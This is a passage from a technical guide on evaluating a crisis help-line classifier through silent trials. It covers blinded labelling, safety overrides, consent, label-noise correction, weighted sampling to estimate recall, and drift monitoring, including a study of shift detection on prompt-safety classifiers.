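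On a help line, the error can also make the classifier look better than it is. A responder who sees a flag for suicide may ask about suicide, and the texter's answer may then justify a tag that the conversation would not otherwise have received. The flag would then count as correct because it had led the responder to raise the topic.

Labellers must not see the classifier's output, since it would sway them. Hiding it isn't enough if they receive the flagged conversations first, or receive only flagged conversations, because they can then guess what the classifier decided. The operator can prevent this by mixing flagged and unflagged conversations in random order.

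People who can change or stop the run should also wait until it ends to see the accuracy results. If they see them every week, they may be tempted to adjust a threshold after a bad week or finish early after a good one. But they need to see technical failures as they happen, since an unnoticed break in the data feed could waste months.

### A worked design from intensive care

Sometimes no record contains the right answer. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) gives a protocol for a silent trial in this situation at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, but reports no trial results. Every minute, the model uses the previous ten minutes of heart rate, blood pressure and other signals to estimate the risk that a child in the 42-bed intensive care unit will deteriorate.

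The developers trained the model to predict cardiac arrest, but children deteriorate in many other ways. Hospital records also don't reliably show when staff noticed a problem and prevented it. A correct alarm in such a case would count as false even if nobody had seen the alarm. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore decided to collect clinicians' judgements at the bedside.

The evaluators are medical trainees who work in the unit but are not responsible for patients while they take part. Each assessment has four steps:

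1. The evaluator goes to the bed and scans a code that opens the patient's page on a tablet. This ensures that they see the patient in person.
2. They place the patient in a broad risk category, without seeing the model's estimate.
3. The tablet shows the model's estimates over time, and the evaluator can drag the latest one to a category they find more sensible.
4. They write down their reasons, which the researchers use to find the kinds of illness that the model misses.

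The trial was to last six months and, at about 200 admissions a month, could cover up to 1,200 patients. The researchers planned to compare results by age group and by the patient's first language, and to log every system failure. They also planned to replay old signals through the new software and compare its output with an existing program's, which would reveal software errors without involving patients.

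Asking for two judgements lets the researchers measure how much seeing the model's estimates changes a clinician's mind. The category from step 2 is a safer label than the corrected value from step 3, which the evaluator gives just after seeing those estimates. Tonekaboni and colleagues planned to measure the model's performance against the corrected value, which probably makes the model look better than it is.

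Even step 2 is fully blind only at a patient's first assessment. An evaluator who returns to the same patient may remember the model's earlier estimates, and evaluators can also read each other's notes on earlier time points on the tablet. A stricter version would use only first assessments to measure accuracy, or divide the work between evaluators who see the model's estimates and others who never do. A help line could adapt the design by asking experienced responders who are not handling the conversation to rate its risk before they see a score.

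### When a silent classifier flags someone in danger

During a live silent run, a classifier may give a conversation a very high score for suicide risk when the responder hasn't noticed any danger. If the run is strictly silent, nobody tells the responder. Researchers face a similar problem when they ask people at risk of suicide to report their thoughts by phone several times a day, and they disagree about what to do.

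The case for strict silence is that nobody yet knows what a high score means. At a precision of 45%, as in the earlier example with a prevalence of 2%, more than half of the people contacted would not be at risk. An unexpected call or a visit from the police could frighten them and discourage them from writing again. Silence also doesn't deprive anyone of help they would otherwise have received, because responders work exactly as they did before the test.

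*SIMON*, a study that tries to predict suicidal thoughts from phone data, gives two reasons for not responding to risk in real time. Experts have not agreed on how to recognise acute risk, and the researchers could not monitor the data continuously because phones uploaded it only over Wi-Fi. They still planned to tell participants beforehand whether their answers would trigger any action, show them local helpline numbers repeatedly, and have a set procedure for emergencies.

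The case for a safety override is that the operator holds information that could save a life, even if the information is unreliable. In *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, 24 experts, including clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and people with personal experience, agreed on how to respond to different levels of risk in real time. According to *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, about 94% agreed that the study team should contact a participant who gives a high-risk answer. *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research* (Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues, 2020) also discusses a duty to watch for harm and intervene.

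*Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* describes such a system in use. An answer above 4 on a 0-to-6 scale of suicidal thoughts, or any report of self-harm, triggered an automatic message to the researchers. The researchers contacted the participant within 15 minutes, and if they got no reply within another 15 minutes, they contacted the parents.

These studies only partly support an override for a classifier. A person's own statement that they intend to die is much better evidence than a score from an untested program, so the 94% agreement doesn't apply directly. The need for an override also depends on who else is reading the messages. A trained responder already reads every message on a crisis line, but there may be no such person in a conversation with a chat assistant, so silence is harder to defend there. The problem seldom arises in a replay of last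 year's conversations, because it is usually too late to act.

An override can be narrow. For example, a clinician with no other part in the test could receive only conversations that score above a very high threshold, read them, and decide whether to alert the responder. The operator should set the rule before the run and record every use of it.

How much the override weakens the test depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* argues that contacting participants whenever they report self-injury would defeat the purpose of a self-injury study and might discourage them from reporting it. Contacting them about suicidal intent would avoid this problem because the study measures something else. A silent test of a suicide classifier can't avoid it, because the override affects the cases being tested.

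Leaving those cases out of the results doesn't solve the problem, because it removes the classifier's clearest successes and makes it look worse. In the table of 1,000 conversations from the first section, the classifier caught 80 of 100 conversations about suicide. If an override applied to 30 of those 80 and the operator dropped them, recall would fall from 80% to 71% (50 of 70) and precision from 47% to 36% (50 of 140).

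The operator can avoid most of this problem if the classifier detects what a conversation is about, because labellers can judge the text up to the point where it was flagged, before anyone stepped in. This isn't possible if the classifier predicts a later event, such as a suicide attempt, because once someone has intervened, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

### Consent and privacy

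*A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning* (McCradden, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) treats silent evaluation as a separate stage of research, between access to stored data and a clinical trial. At this stage, ethics boards may allow researchers to proceed without asking each patient for consent. The board in Toronto did so for the intensive care trial because the trial would not change anyone's care and the unit lacked the research staff to ask every patient. The trainees who acted as evaluators took part voluntarily and received compensation.

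The board that reviewed *Extracting Pulmonary Embolism Diagnoses From Radiology Impressions Using GPT-4o*, a study that classified radiology report text, gave similar reasons. It added that the waiver would not harm patients' rights or welfare, and it required the researchers to give patients further information where appropriate.

A safety override weakens the main reason for such a waiver, because the test changes what happens to some people. Harvard Medical School's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues that researchers must at least tell patients about an AI trial that may affect clinical decisions. An operator who wants an override should ask the ethics board to review the run as an intervention and should tell users about it.

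Telling users about the test is reasonable even when the run is strictly silent. Someone in a crisis can't be expected to study a consent form, but a short notice can explain that the service is testing software on its conversations and how long it keeps the data. It should also say that nobody is watching the software's output, so that users don't rely on the software to get them help.

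## Labelling a new batch and measuring performance on it

A silent run produces a log of scores and flags. To calculate precision and recall, the operator also needs the true class of each conversation. Labels can come from tags assigned in routine work, people who label conversations for the test, later events, or a language model that grades conversations. All four sources contain mistakes, and each source's mistakes distort the results differently.

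### Where the labels come from

Routine tags are the easiest labels to obtain, and in a silent run the classifier doesn't influence them. But at Kids Help Phone a single responder chooses the tags, usually without review. Responders may differ in how freely they tag, and a busy one may record only the main issue. The classifier was also trained on such tags, so it may repeat the same mistakes.

Obadinma and colleagues asked experienced responders to tag 40 conversations without seeing the classifier's suggestions. The responders' tags agreed more with the classifier's (average F1 0.64) than with the original tags (0.47). The researchers chose difficult conversations, including a few whose original tags looked wrong, so these scores don't measure how reliable the original tags are in general.

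Having several people label each item reduces the effect of individual mistakes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Measured against labels settled by policy specialists, a majority vote of three trained reviewers had an F1 about three points higher than a single reviewer's in two policy areas. Voting doesn't remove mistakes that all the reviewers make, such as those caused by unclear instructions. Researchers following *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a reporting guideline for orthopaedic research, should state whether the reviewers were blind to the model's output.

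Even experts disagree about labels. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a model's reply was desirable. Two people who each called a random half of the replies desirable would agree 50% of the time. For a rare class, the agreement rate is even less informative. Two people who each tag a random 2% of conversations will agree on 96% of them, nearly always because neither used the tag. How often a second labeller confirms the first one's tag is a more useful figure to report.

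Another expert can settle disagreements between the classifier and the labels. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which a generative model extracted quality measures from hospital records. Nearly half of its disagreements with human staff turned out to be human errors. But reviewing only the disagreements can raise the classifier's measured performance and not lower it, because mistakes it shares with the labellers still count as correct. The expert should therefore also review a random sample of the cases where the classifier and the labels agree.

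If a classifier predicts an event, such as a suicide attempt, the event can be the label. *High Time for Pathology AI* lists later outcomes, along with expert consensus and additional laboratory tests, as possible reference standards where pathologists disagree. Outcomes don't depend on how anyone reads the text, but they are slow to arrive and often incomplete. A correct warning may count as a false alarm because a help line rarely learns what happened to a texter who never writes again. The same can happen if the responder's help prevents the attempt, even in a silent run. Recent conversations have also had less time for the event to occur, so an operator who counts attempts within 90 days has to leave out the last 90 days of conversations. Otherwise, the newest weeks will seem to contain fewer true cases.

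A language-model grader can label a whole batch within hours. At Pinterest, using one cut the cost of labelling by more than a factor of ten. However, recall varied between models, from 14 points below a single human reviewer's to 8 points above. A grader can also repeat one mistake across thousands of conversations, and a grader that resembles the classifier may make the same mistakes as the classifier.

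Operators therefore have to check the grader against human labels. Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) did this for a retailer's chatbot logs in *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents*, using 12,980 human-labelled records. The best grader reached an F1 of 0.93, averaged over classes. Each record had only one human label, so they describe the score as agreement with the available labels, not with a human consensus.

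### Why agreement with noisy labels is not accuracy

Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations are about suicide, and responders tag 80 of them plus 45 of the other 900. Measured against the responders' tags, a classifier that flags exactly the 100 conversations about suicide has a precision of 80% (80 of 100), a recall of 64% (80 of 125) and an F1 of 0.71. A classifier that copied every mistake the responders made would get a perfect score, although it missed 20 conversations about suicide and raised 45 false alarms.

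If the labeller's own error rates are known, the operator can correct the estimated share of conversations in the class. Let s be a grader's recall, e its false positive rate and π the true share. The grader then marks a share

p = sπ + e(1 − π),

and solving for π gives

π = (p − e) / (s − e).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders. In the paper's example, s is 0.9 and e is 0.3, so the uncorrected result is too high when the true share is below 75% and too low when it is above.

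The correction is fragile for rare classes. If 2% of conversations belong to the class, this grader marks 31.2% of them, and the formula recovers the 2%. But if the operator had estimated e as 0.29 instead of 0.30, the answer would be 3.6%. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected share:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² e(1 − e)/m₀ + π² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − e)².

Here n is the number of conversations the grader labels, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-checked conversations inside and outside the class. When n is large and the class is rare, the middle term dominates, so most of the human checks should be of conversations outside the class. With m₀ = 200, the margin of error around the 2% is about ten percentage points, no matter how many conversations the grader labels.

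The correction also assumes that s and e are the same in the batch where people measured them and the batch being corrected. It therefore still works if only the prevalence changes, but not if new slang makes the grader worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much this can matter when one grader is used to compare two language models. In a simulation where s − e was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting both with shared error rates gave a worse comparison than no correction. On real biology questions, a shared correction ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence. The same problem arises with two batches of conversations, so people should check a sample from each.

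### Why recall is hard to measure for a rare class

Measuring precision requires labels only for flagged conversations. Measuring recall also requires an estimate of how many positives the classifier missed, and these may be scattered among a huge number of unflagged conversations.

Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of 100,000 conversations. People label 300 random flagged conversations and find 180 true cases, which implies 600 among all 1,000. They also label 1,000 random unflagged conversations and find two true cases, which implies 198 misses among the remaining 99,000. Estimated recall is

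600 / (600 + 198) = 75%.

The estimate of 198 misses depends on two conversations. Its 95% interval runs from about 24 to 714, so recall could be anywhere from 46% to 96%, even if the 600 were exact. Precision is 60%, with a margin of about 5.5 points. Reducing the margin for recall to ten points would take about 7,000 labels from unflagged conversations.

Small labelling errors also matter at such low rates. If labellers wrongly mark 0.1% of the unflagged conversations that don't belong to the class, they add about 99 false misses and estimated recall drops to 67%. A second person can quickly check every reported miss because there are so few, but this won't find misses that the first labeller overlooked.

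Large companies have the same difficulty. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about five. Meta can estimate only an upper limit on the prevalence of violations that users very rarely see.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

If many misses score just below the threshold, labels from that range are more informative. The operator can divide the unflagged conversations into bands by score and label a larger share of the upper bands. The table applies this to the same 99,000 conversations, with a threshold of 0.25. The numbers are invented, and in a real test the operator would not know how many misses each band contains.

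| Score | Conversations | Misses | Labels, simple random sample | Labels, weighted sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.25 | 3,000 | 150 | 30 | 300 |
| 0.02 to 0.10 | 16,000 | 40 | 162 | 350 |
| Below 0.02 | 80,000 | 8 | 808 | 350 |
| Total | 99,000 | 198 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The weighted sample should find about 16 misses instead of two. To allow for the uneven sampling, each labelled conversation i gets a weight wᵢ = 1/qᵢ, where qᵢ is the chance that the design selected it. Let yᵢ be 1 if the conversation belongs to the class and 0 otherwise, and let zᵢ be 1 if the classifier flagged it and 0 otherwise. Then

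estimated recall = Σ wᵢzᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢyᵢ.

Each labelled conversation's weight is the number of conversations in its band divided by the number labelled. Suppose labellers find 15 misses in the top band, one in the middle band and none in the lowest. The weights are 10 in the top band and about 46 in the middle one, so the estimate is 150 + 46 = 196 misses. The 180 true cases found among the flagged conversations each have a weight of 1,000/300, which gives an estimated 600 true cases. Estimated recall is therefore 600/(600 + 196), or 75% again. Without the weights, it would be 180/(180 + 16), or 92%, because the sample includes 30% of flagged conversations but only 1% of the others.

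The variance of the estimated number of misses is approximately

Σ Nₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ,

where band h has Nₕ conversations, nₕ labels and a share pₕ of misses. For the counts in the table, the standard error drops from 140 misses to 71, and the approximate margin for recall drops from 26 points to 13. A simple random sample would need almost 4,000 labels to do as well.

This calculation can understate the uncertainty. If labellers find no misses in the lowest band, its estimated variance is zero, but finding none in 350 is still compatible with a rate of 1%, or about 800 misses. The narrower interval is therefore valid only if the lowest band contains almost no misses. New slang could put many misses there, because a classifier may give very low scores to conversations that use words it has never seen. The operator can label more conversations from the lowest band, or use a keyword list or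 a grader to choose which of them get a higher chance of selection.

Poor scores make the sampling less efficient but don't bias the estimate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes this argument for measuring the recall of content moderation. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, the estimates stayed accurate on average when the scores used for sampling became less informative, but the intervals widened by 27% to 63%. The lack of bias is useful in a silent test because the scores may have become less reliable for the new batch.

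Published gains from using scores to choose which items to label vary. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages. Labelling 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. At Pinterest, selecting content by views and risk score found 6 to 11 times as many violations as selecting by views alone, for the same number of labels.

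Some methods give every item its own chance of selection instead of using bands. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes this as generally more effective, and *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) uses it to estimate F1 for rare categories. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines bands with individual chances to estimate a classifier's error rate. On one dataset with an error rate of 0.44%, labelling 500 items chosen this way was as useful as labelling about 3,200 random ones. But on a small set of breast cancer data, using individual chances without bands did slightly worse than random sampling.

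Favouring high-scoring items too strongly can also make the estimate less precise. In the Pinterest simulation, selecting items in proportion to their score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Selecting in proportion to the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times wider than selecting in proportion to the score itself, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

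### How averages can hide a failed class

There are three common ways to combine the results of a classifier with many classes into one F1 score. The sample average is the mean of the F1 scores for each conversation. The macro average is the mean of the F1 scores for each class. The micro average is a single F1 score calculated from the total numbers of correct flags, false alarms and misses across all decisions.

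Suppose 1,000 conversations carry 1,500 true tags from ten classes, and the classifier has an F1 of 0.80 on every class. The class for physical abuse accounts for only 20 of the true tags. Now suppose the classifier stops flagging physical abuse altogether:

- The micro average drops from 0.80 to 0.79, because the 20 misses are a tiny part of all decisions.
- The sample average drops by at most 0.02, because only 20 of the 1,000 conversations contain a missed physical abuse tag. Those with other tags that the classifier got right still receive partial credit.
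- The macro average drops to 0.72, which is easier to notice. But if F1 on the other nine classes rose to 0.89, the macro average would return to 0.80.

Macro averages also become less sensitive to failure in any one class as the number of classes grows. One task in the retail chatbot study had 156 classes, so complete failure in one class would lower the macro average by less than 0.01. Macro averages are noisy in small batches too, because a class with three true cases counts as much as one with 3,000.

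Accuracy over all decisions is even less informative. An early version of the Kids Help Phone classifier got 94% of its tag decisions right, but got all 19 right in only 34% of conversations. An average can still help summarise a batch, but the decision to launch should depend on separate results, with intervals, for every class in which a miss could cause serious harm.

### Comparing the batch with the retrospective test set

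A fair comparison between the retrospective and new results requires the same labelling method for both. If the retrospective result relies on routine tags and the new one on blind review, the difference between them reflects the change in labelling as well as any change in performance. The operator can have the same reviewers label a sample of old conversations along with the new ones, in random order and without dates.

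The operator then calculates an interval for the difference. If recall is r₁ on n₁ true cases in the retrospective set and r₂ on n₂ true cases in the new batch, the approximate 95% interval is

(r₂ − r₁) ± 1.96 × √(r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂).

Suppose recall was 82% on 2,000 old cases and is 78% on 200 new ones. The difference is −4 points, with an interval from −10 to +2. The interval includes zero, so the drop is not statistically significant, but recall may have fallen by as much as ten points.

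The operator can avoid this problem by setting a margin of acceptable loss before the run. If the margin is five points, the classifier passes only if the whole interval is above −5 and fails if the whole interval is below −5. Here the interval includes −5, so the result is undecided and the operator needs more labels. The margin should be smaller for classes where misses do more harm.

The absence of a statistically significant drop is especially weak evidence in a small batch. With 50 new true cases, a real drop in recall from 82% to 72% would be significant only about one time in three. An operator who required only that there be no significant drop would be more likely to approve a bad classifier after collecting less data. If the operator instead required evidence that recall had fallen by less than a set margin, collecting too little data would make approval harder. If recall hasn't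 changed, the new batch needs about 600 true cases for an 80% chance of showing that any drop is smaller than five percentage points.

The formula assumes independent cases with equal weights. For a weighted sample, the operator can use the bootstrap instead, redrawing the labelled conversations at random with replacement thousands of times, recalculating recall each time and taking the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The operator should redraw each band separately, to match the original sampling design. If many people write more than once, redrawing people instead of conversations accounts for the dependence between conversations from the same person.

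The comparison has to use the threshold that the classifier will use in practice, because the AUC can stay stable even when all the scores shift. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023), in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*, suggest also comparing the two sets at every threshold. They add the squared differences in recall and in specificity (the share of items outside the class that the classifier does not flag), then average the sum over all thresholds. A large value means that a threshold chosen on the old data may behave differently on the new data.

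### Results by week and by subgroup

An average over the whole run can hide a recent failure. If recall is 82% for five months and 50% in the sixth, with equal numbers of cases each month, the overall figure is about 77%. Weekly results can also help distinguish a sudden fault from gradual change.

Weekly recall is very noisy for a rare class. With eight true cases a week and recall of about 80%, the margin of error is roughly 28 percentage points. Most services will have to combine several weeks of data to measure recall and use weekly figures only for precision and the flag rate. Pinterest can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in the prevalence of violations from one week to the next, but it uses 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area. Dobi and colleagues found that inconsistent labelling and shifts in topic often caused more daily variation than sampling error did. When the estimate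 jumps, they relabel the same items and have specialists check those that influenced it most.

Subgroup results have the same problem with small numbers. Obadinma and colleagues reported results on the retrospective test set for 27 demographic groups. One of these groups, First Nations users, had only ten conversations. Recall was 0.73 for this group and at least 0.80 for every other group. If the ten conversations carried 20 tags, the margin of error would be about 20 points, so the data can't show whether the classifier works worse for First Nations users.

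The researchers nevertheless concluded that performance in the groups did not differ significantly from the overall result. They cite a t-test with a p-value below 0.001, which would normally indicate a difference. In any case, one test across all the groups can't establish that the classifier works equally well for each.

Testing many groups separately creates the opposite risk. If 20 groups don't differ, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent tests will show a significant difference at the 5% level. Testing only the groups named in the pass mark, each with its own margin, reduces this risk. If a group is too small for a clear result, the operator can label more of its conversations and use weights to correct the overall result, or combine several batches.

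## What can be learned before labels arrive

Labelling a new batch can take weeks, but the classifier's scores are available immediately. The operator can use the scores and inputs to detect changes in the data. To judge from them whether the classifier has become less accurate, the operator must assume something about how the labels relate to the text, and testing that assumption requires labels.

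### Changes in flag rate, scores and inputs

The flag rate is the simplest figure to track, and Anthropic reports it for the safety classifiers covered later. But a rise in the flag rate can come with higher or lower precision. In the earlier example with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate, when prevalence rose from 2% to 5%, the flag rate rose from 3.6% to 5.9% and precision rose too. If prevalence had stayed at 2% and the false positive rate had risen to 4.4%, the flag rate would also have reached 5.9%, but precision would have fallen from 45% to 27%.

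The flag rate also ignores changes that don't move scores across the threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compares the whole distribution of scores. If F(x) is the share of scores at or below x, the statistic is the largest gap between the old and new shares:

D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|.

For example, the five old scores might be 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60, and the five new ones 0.08, 0.25, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. The table shows the gap at some of these values.

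| x | Old scores at or below x | New scores at or below x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | 0% | 0.4 |
| 0.10 | 60% | 20% | 0.4 |
| 0.20 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| 0.30 | 80% | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.60 | 100% | 80% | 0.2 |

The largest gap is at 0.20, so D = 0.6. This is weak evidence of a change, because two random samples of five from the same distribution differ by at least 0.6 about 36% of the time. With 1,000 scores in each set, a gap of about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level, and with 100,000 a gap of 0.006 is enough. Tests on a busy service will therefore show significant changes almost constantly. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

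The operator can also train a second classifier to tell old items from new ones. If it does better than chance on items it wasn't trained on, the inputs have changed. This can reveal a change in the mix of users even when no single conversation looks unusual. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) applies this test to photographs of the retina. About 150 images from each set were enough to detect photographs of worse quality than any in the original data. A change in the mix of male and female patients, whose sex people can't see in such images, required 30,000 training images for a detection rate of 79%.

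### Shifts without a loss of accuracy, and losses without a shift

A real change in the data may not harm a classifier's performance. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A test that combined the images with a classifier's outputs detected the change, after a delay, while the classifier's average AUC stayed about the same. In simulations, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. An alarm therefore doesn't establish that performance has fallen or measure how much the population has changed.

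In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested two monitors on changes that could not affect the outputs of their X-ray classifiers. Each output is a weighted sum of 1,024 internal numbers, and some changes to those numbers cancel out in every sum. A monitor that tracked the internal numbers raised an alarm for all six such changes, while one that tracked five of the outputs raised none. When the researchers altered the images, for example by blurring them, the first monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the second in 52%.

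The outputs predicted some kinds of harm better than others. The average change in predicted probabilities was the best guide to how much the Brier score would worsen, but it gave larger errors for the loss of AUC than simply predicting the average loss. Badea and colleagues conclude that an alarm about internal numbers can justify checking the equipment and preprocessing, but that a model should be withdrawn only if there is a signal linked to actual harm.

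Accuracy can also fall while the scores stay the same, because concept shift changes the correct labels for the same text. In the first section's table, 80 of 170 flags for suicide were correct. If a new rule moved 30 of those 80 conversations to another tag, precision would drop from 47% to 29% with no change in the scores.

Solozobov demonstrated this on 1.37 million loans by changing the labels but not the applicants' data. All four label-free indicators necessarily stayed exactly the same. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that more unlabelled data can provide an ever more precise description of the new inputs but can't be used to determine their labels unless some assumption links the old data to the new.

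According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the usual assumption is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but P(y|x) stays the same. The operator can then estimate accuracy on the new batch by giving more weight to old labelled items that resemble it. Suppose a classifier was right on 90% of short conversations and 70% of long ones, and 80% of the old conversations were short, so its overall accuracy was 86%. If only half of the new conversations are short, the estimate falls to 80%. This estimate is correct only if accuracy within each group hasn't changed.

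### The suitability filter

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, use the classifier's outputs to test whether accuracy has fallen by more than a set margin. The filter has four steps:

1. It computes 12 signals for each item, such as the highest class probability, the ratio of the two highest probabilities, and how evenly the probability is spread over the classes.
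2. A logistic regression, trained on labelled data from the original period, converts these signals into the probability that the classifier is right.
3. The filter averages these probabilities over the old test set and over the new batch, which gives two estimated accuracies.
4. A one-sided t-test checks whether the data rule out a drop larger than the margin. If so, the filter returns "suitable", and otherwise "inconclusive".

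Suppose the estimated accuracies are 90% on the old data and 88% on the new, the margin is five points, and the item probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.15. With 1,000 items in each set, the standard error of the difference is 0.7 points, so the filter returns "suitable". With only 20 new items, the standard error is 3.4 points, so the filter returns "inconclusive".

The test is valid only if the estimated probabilities are right on average in the new batch. If they overstate accuracy there by four points, the true accuracy is 84%, but the filter still approves the classifier. Pouget and colleagues propose labelling a small sample of new data and correcting the margin:

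m′ = m + Δ_old − Δ_new,

where Δ is estimated minus actual accuracy. In the example the new margin is 5 + 0 − 4 = 1 point, so the estimated drop of two points no longer passes. But 50 labels measure accuracy only to within about ten points, so the correction can be less accurate than the margin it is meant to correct.

The researchers omitted this correction from their experiments and set the margin to zero. They compared old and new batches of satellite images nearly 29,000 times. The filter never returned "suitable" in the about 8,400 comparisons where accuracy was at least three points lower on the new batch, and it returned "suitable" over 80% of the time when accuracy was more than three points higher. The comparisons are far from independent because they reuse 46 batches and three trained models. On online comments labelled for toxicity, 93% of the filter's decisions were correct, but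 those batches all came from the original distribution, so they don't show how well the filter works when the distribution changes.

The filter is designed only for covariate shift and average accuracy. Even if it estimated average accuracy perfectly, a classifier that stopped using a rare tag such as Suicide could pass.

Other monitors test how easily a model can learn to contradict its own predictions. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) train part of a model to reject the model's predictions on a new batch while still classifying labelled old items correctly. These two goals conflict more when the new items resemble the old ones. The method often worked in their experiments. However, their proof that it detects harmful shifts covers only extreme cases, and the condition the proof requires held on none of the ten datasets where they checked it.

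### Monitoring safety classifiers as prompts arrive

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested KS monitoring on four classifiers that score prompts for harm, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or prompts in Singlish. After every prompt, the monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream.

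Repeated comparisons make false alarms more likely, so a significance threshold meant for a single comparison would be too low. Leong ran 50 streams with no shift, recorded the largest KS statistic in each, and set the alarm at the 97th percentile of those maxima.

All 800 test runs eventually raised an alarm. Leong counted 694 of them, or 86.8%, as valid detections. In the other 106, the alarm came before the shift, or a matching stream without a shift also raised one. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Averages for each combination of classifier and source ranged from 23.5 to 93.9 prompts. False alarm rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% of the streams without a shift, but these streams overlapped with the data that set the thresholds, so the rates may be too low.

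These delays are for an abrupt change from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Even a perfect classifier's scores would have jumped and raised an alarm, so the study measures detection of a new mix of prompts, not lost accuracy. Smaller changes took longer to detect. In a simulation that mixed shifted scores into ordinary traffic, the KS monitor detected the change at least 80% of the time only once shifted scores made up 20% of the traffic, and it took 365 prompts on average. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations, detected a 4% share after about 931 prompts. A rise in the prevalence of suicide from 2% to 5% would be an even smaller change.

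Varied but harmless prompts also caused false alarms. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, the KS monitor's false alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. A help line would similarly need to calibrate on data that include exam periods and holidays.

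Leong also tried to restore reliable predictions after an alarm by using conformal prediction. This method gives each item a set of plausible labels, using a cutoff chosen on labelled data so that the set contains the true label 90% of the time. The system abstains unless the set contains exactly one label. To adapt to the shift, Leong gave more weight to the old labelled examples that most resembled the new prompts.

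Reweighting largely failed for three of the four classifiers, raising the share of sets that contained the true label by at most ten percentage points on any of the three kinds of shift tested. For Llama Guard 3 on paraphrased prompts, the share had dropped from 89% to 17.5%, and reweighting raised it only to 19%. The fourth classifier, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, improved from 39.5% to 78.5% on the same kind of prompt but gained only two points on another kind.

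The weights came from a model trained to tell old embeddings from new ones. For the three classifiers where the attempt failed, this model separated the old and new embeddings perfectly, so every old example received the same minimum weight and the reweighting had no effect. Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers raised the share for Llama Guard 3 from 55.5% to 88.5% on one kind of shift. But the old labelled examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so this gain may not carry over to ordinary changes in traffic.

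### Healthy indicators on a failed classifier

Indicators that don't need labels can look best when a classifier has failed completely. In *The dashboard says "perfect"*, Ahmed, Rahaman and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to sort network traffic into harmless traffic and six kinds of attack. They used recordings from 2017 and 2018, training on one year and testing on the other. The average F1 across classes was 0.96 to 0.99 within the training year but 0.21 to 0.44 in the other year. Attackers' tools had changed, and some new attacks resembled the old harmless traffic.

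The researchers compared 16 variants, including several meant to adapt to the new data. One neural network labelled everything harmless, so its recall was zero for every kind of attack. Two common indicators nevertheless rated it highly:

- Average thresholded confidence estimated its accuracy at 100%, when the true figure was 28.5% on one year's data and 44.9% on the other's. This method finds the confidence level that matches accuracy on old data. If a classifier was right on 95% of old items, for example, the method picks the level that 95% of them exceeded. It then takes the share of new items above that level as the new accuracy. The failed network was more than 99% confident about everything, so every item counted as correct.
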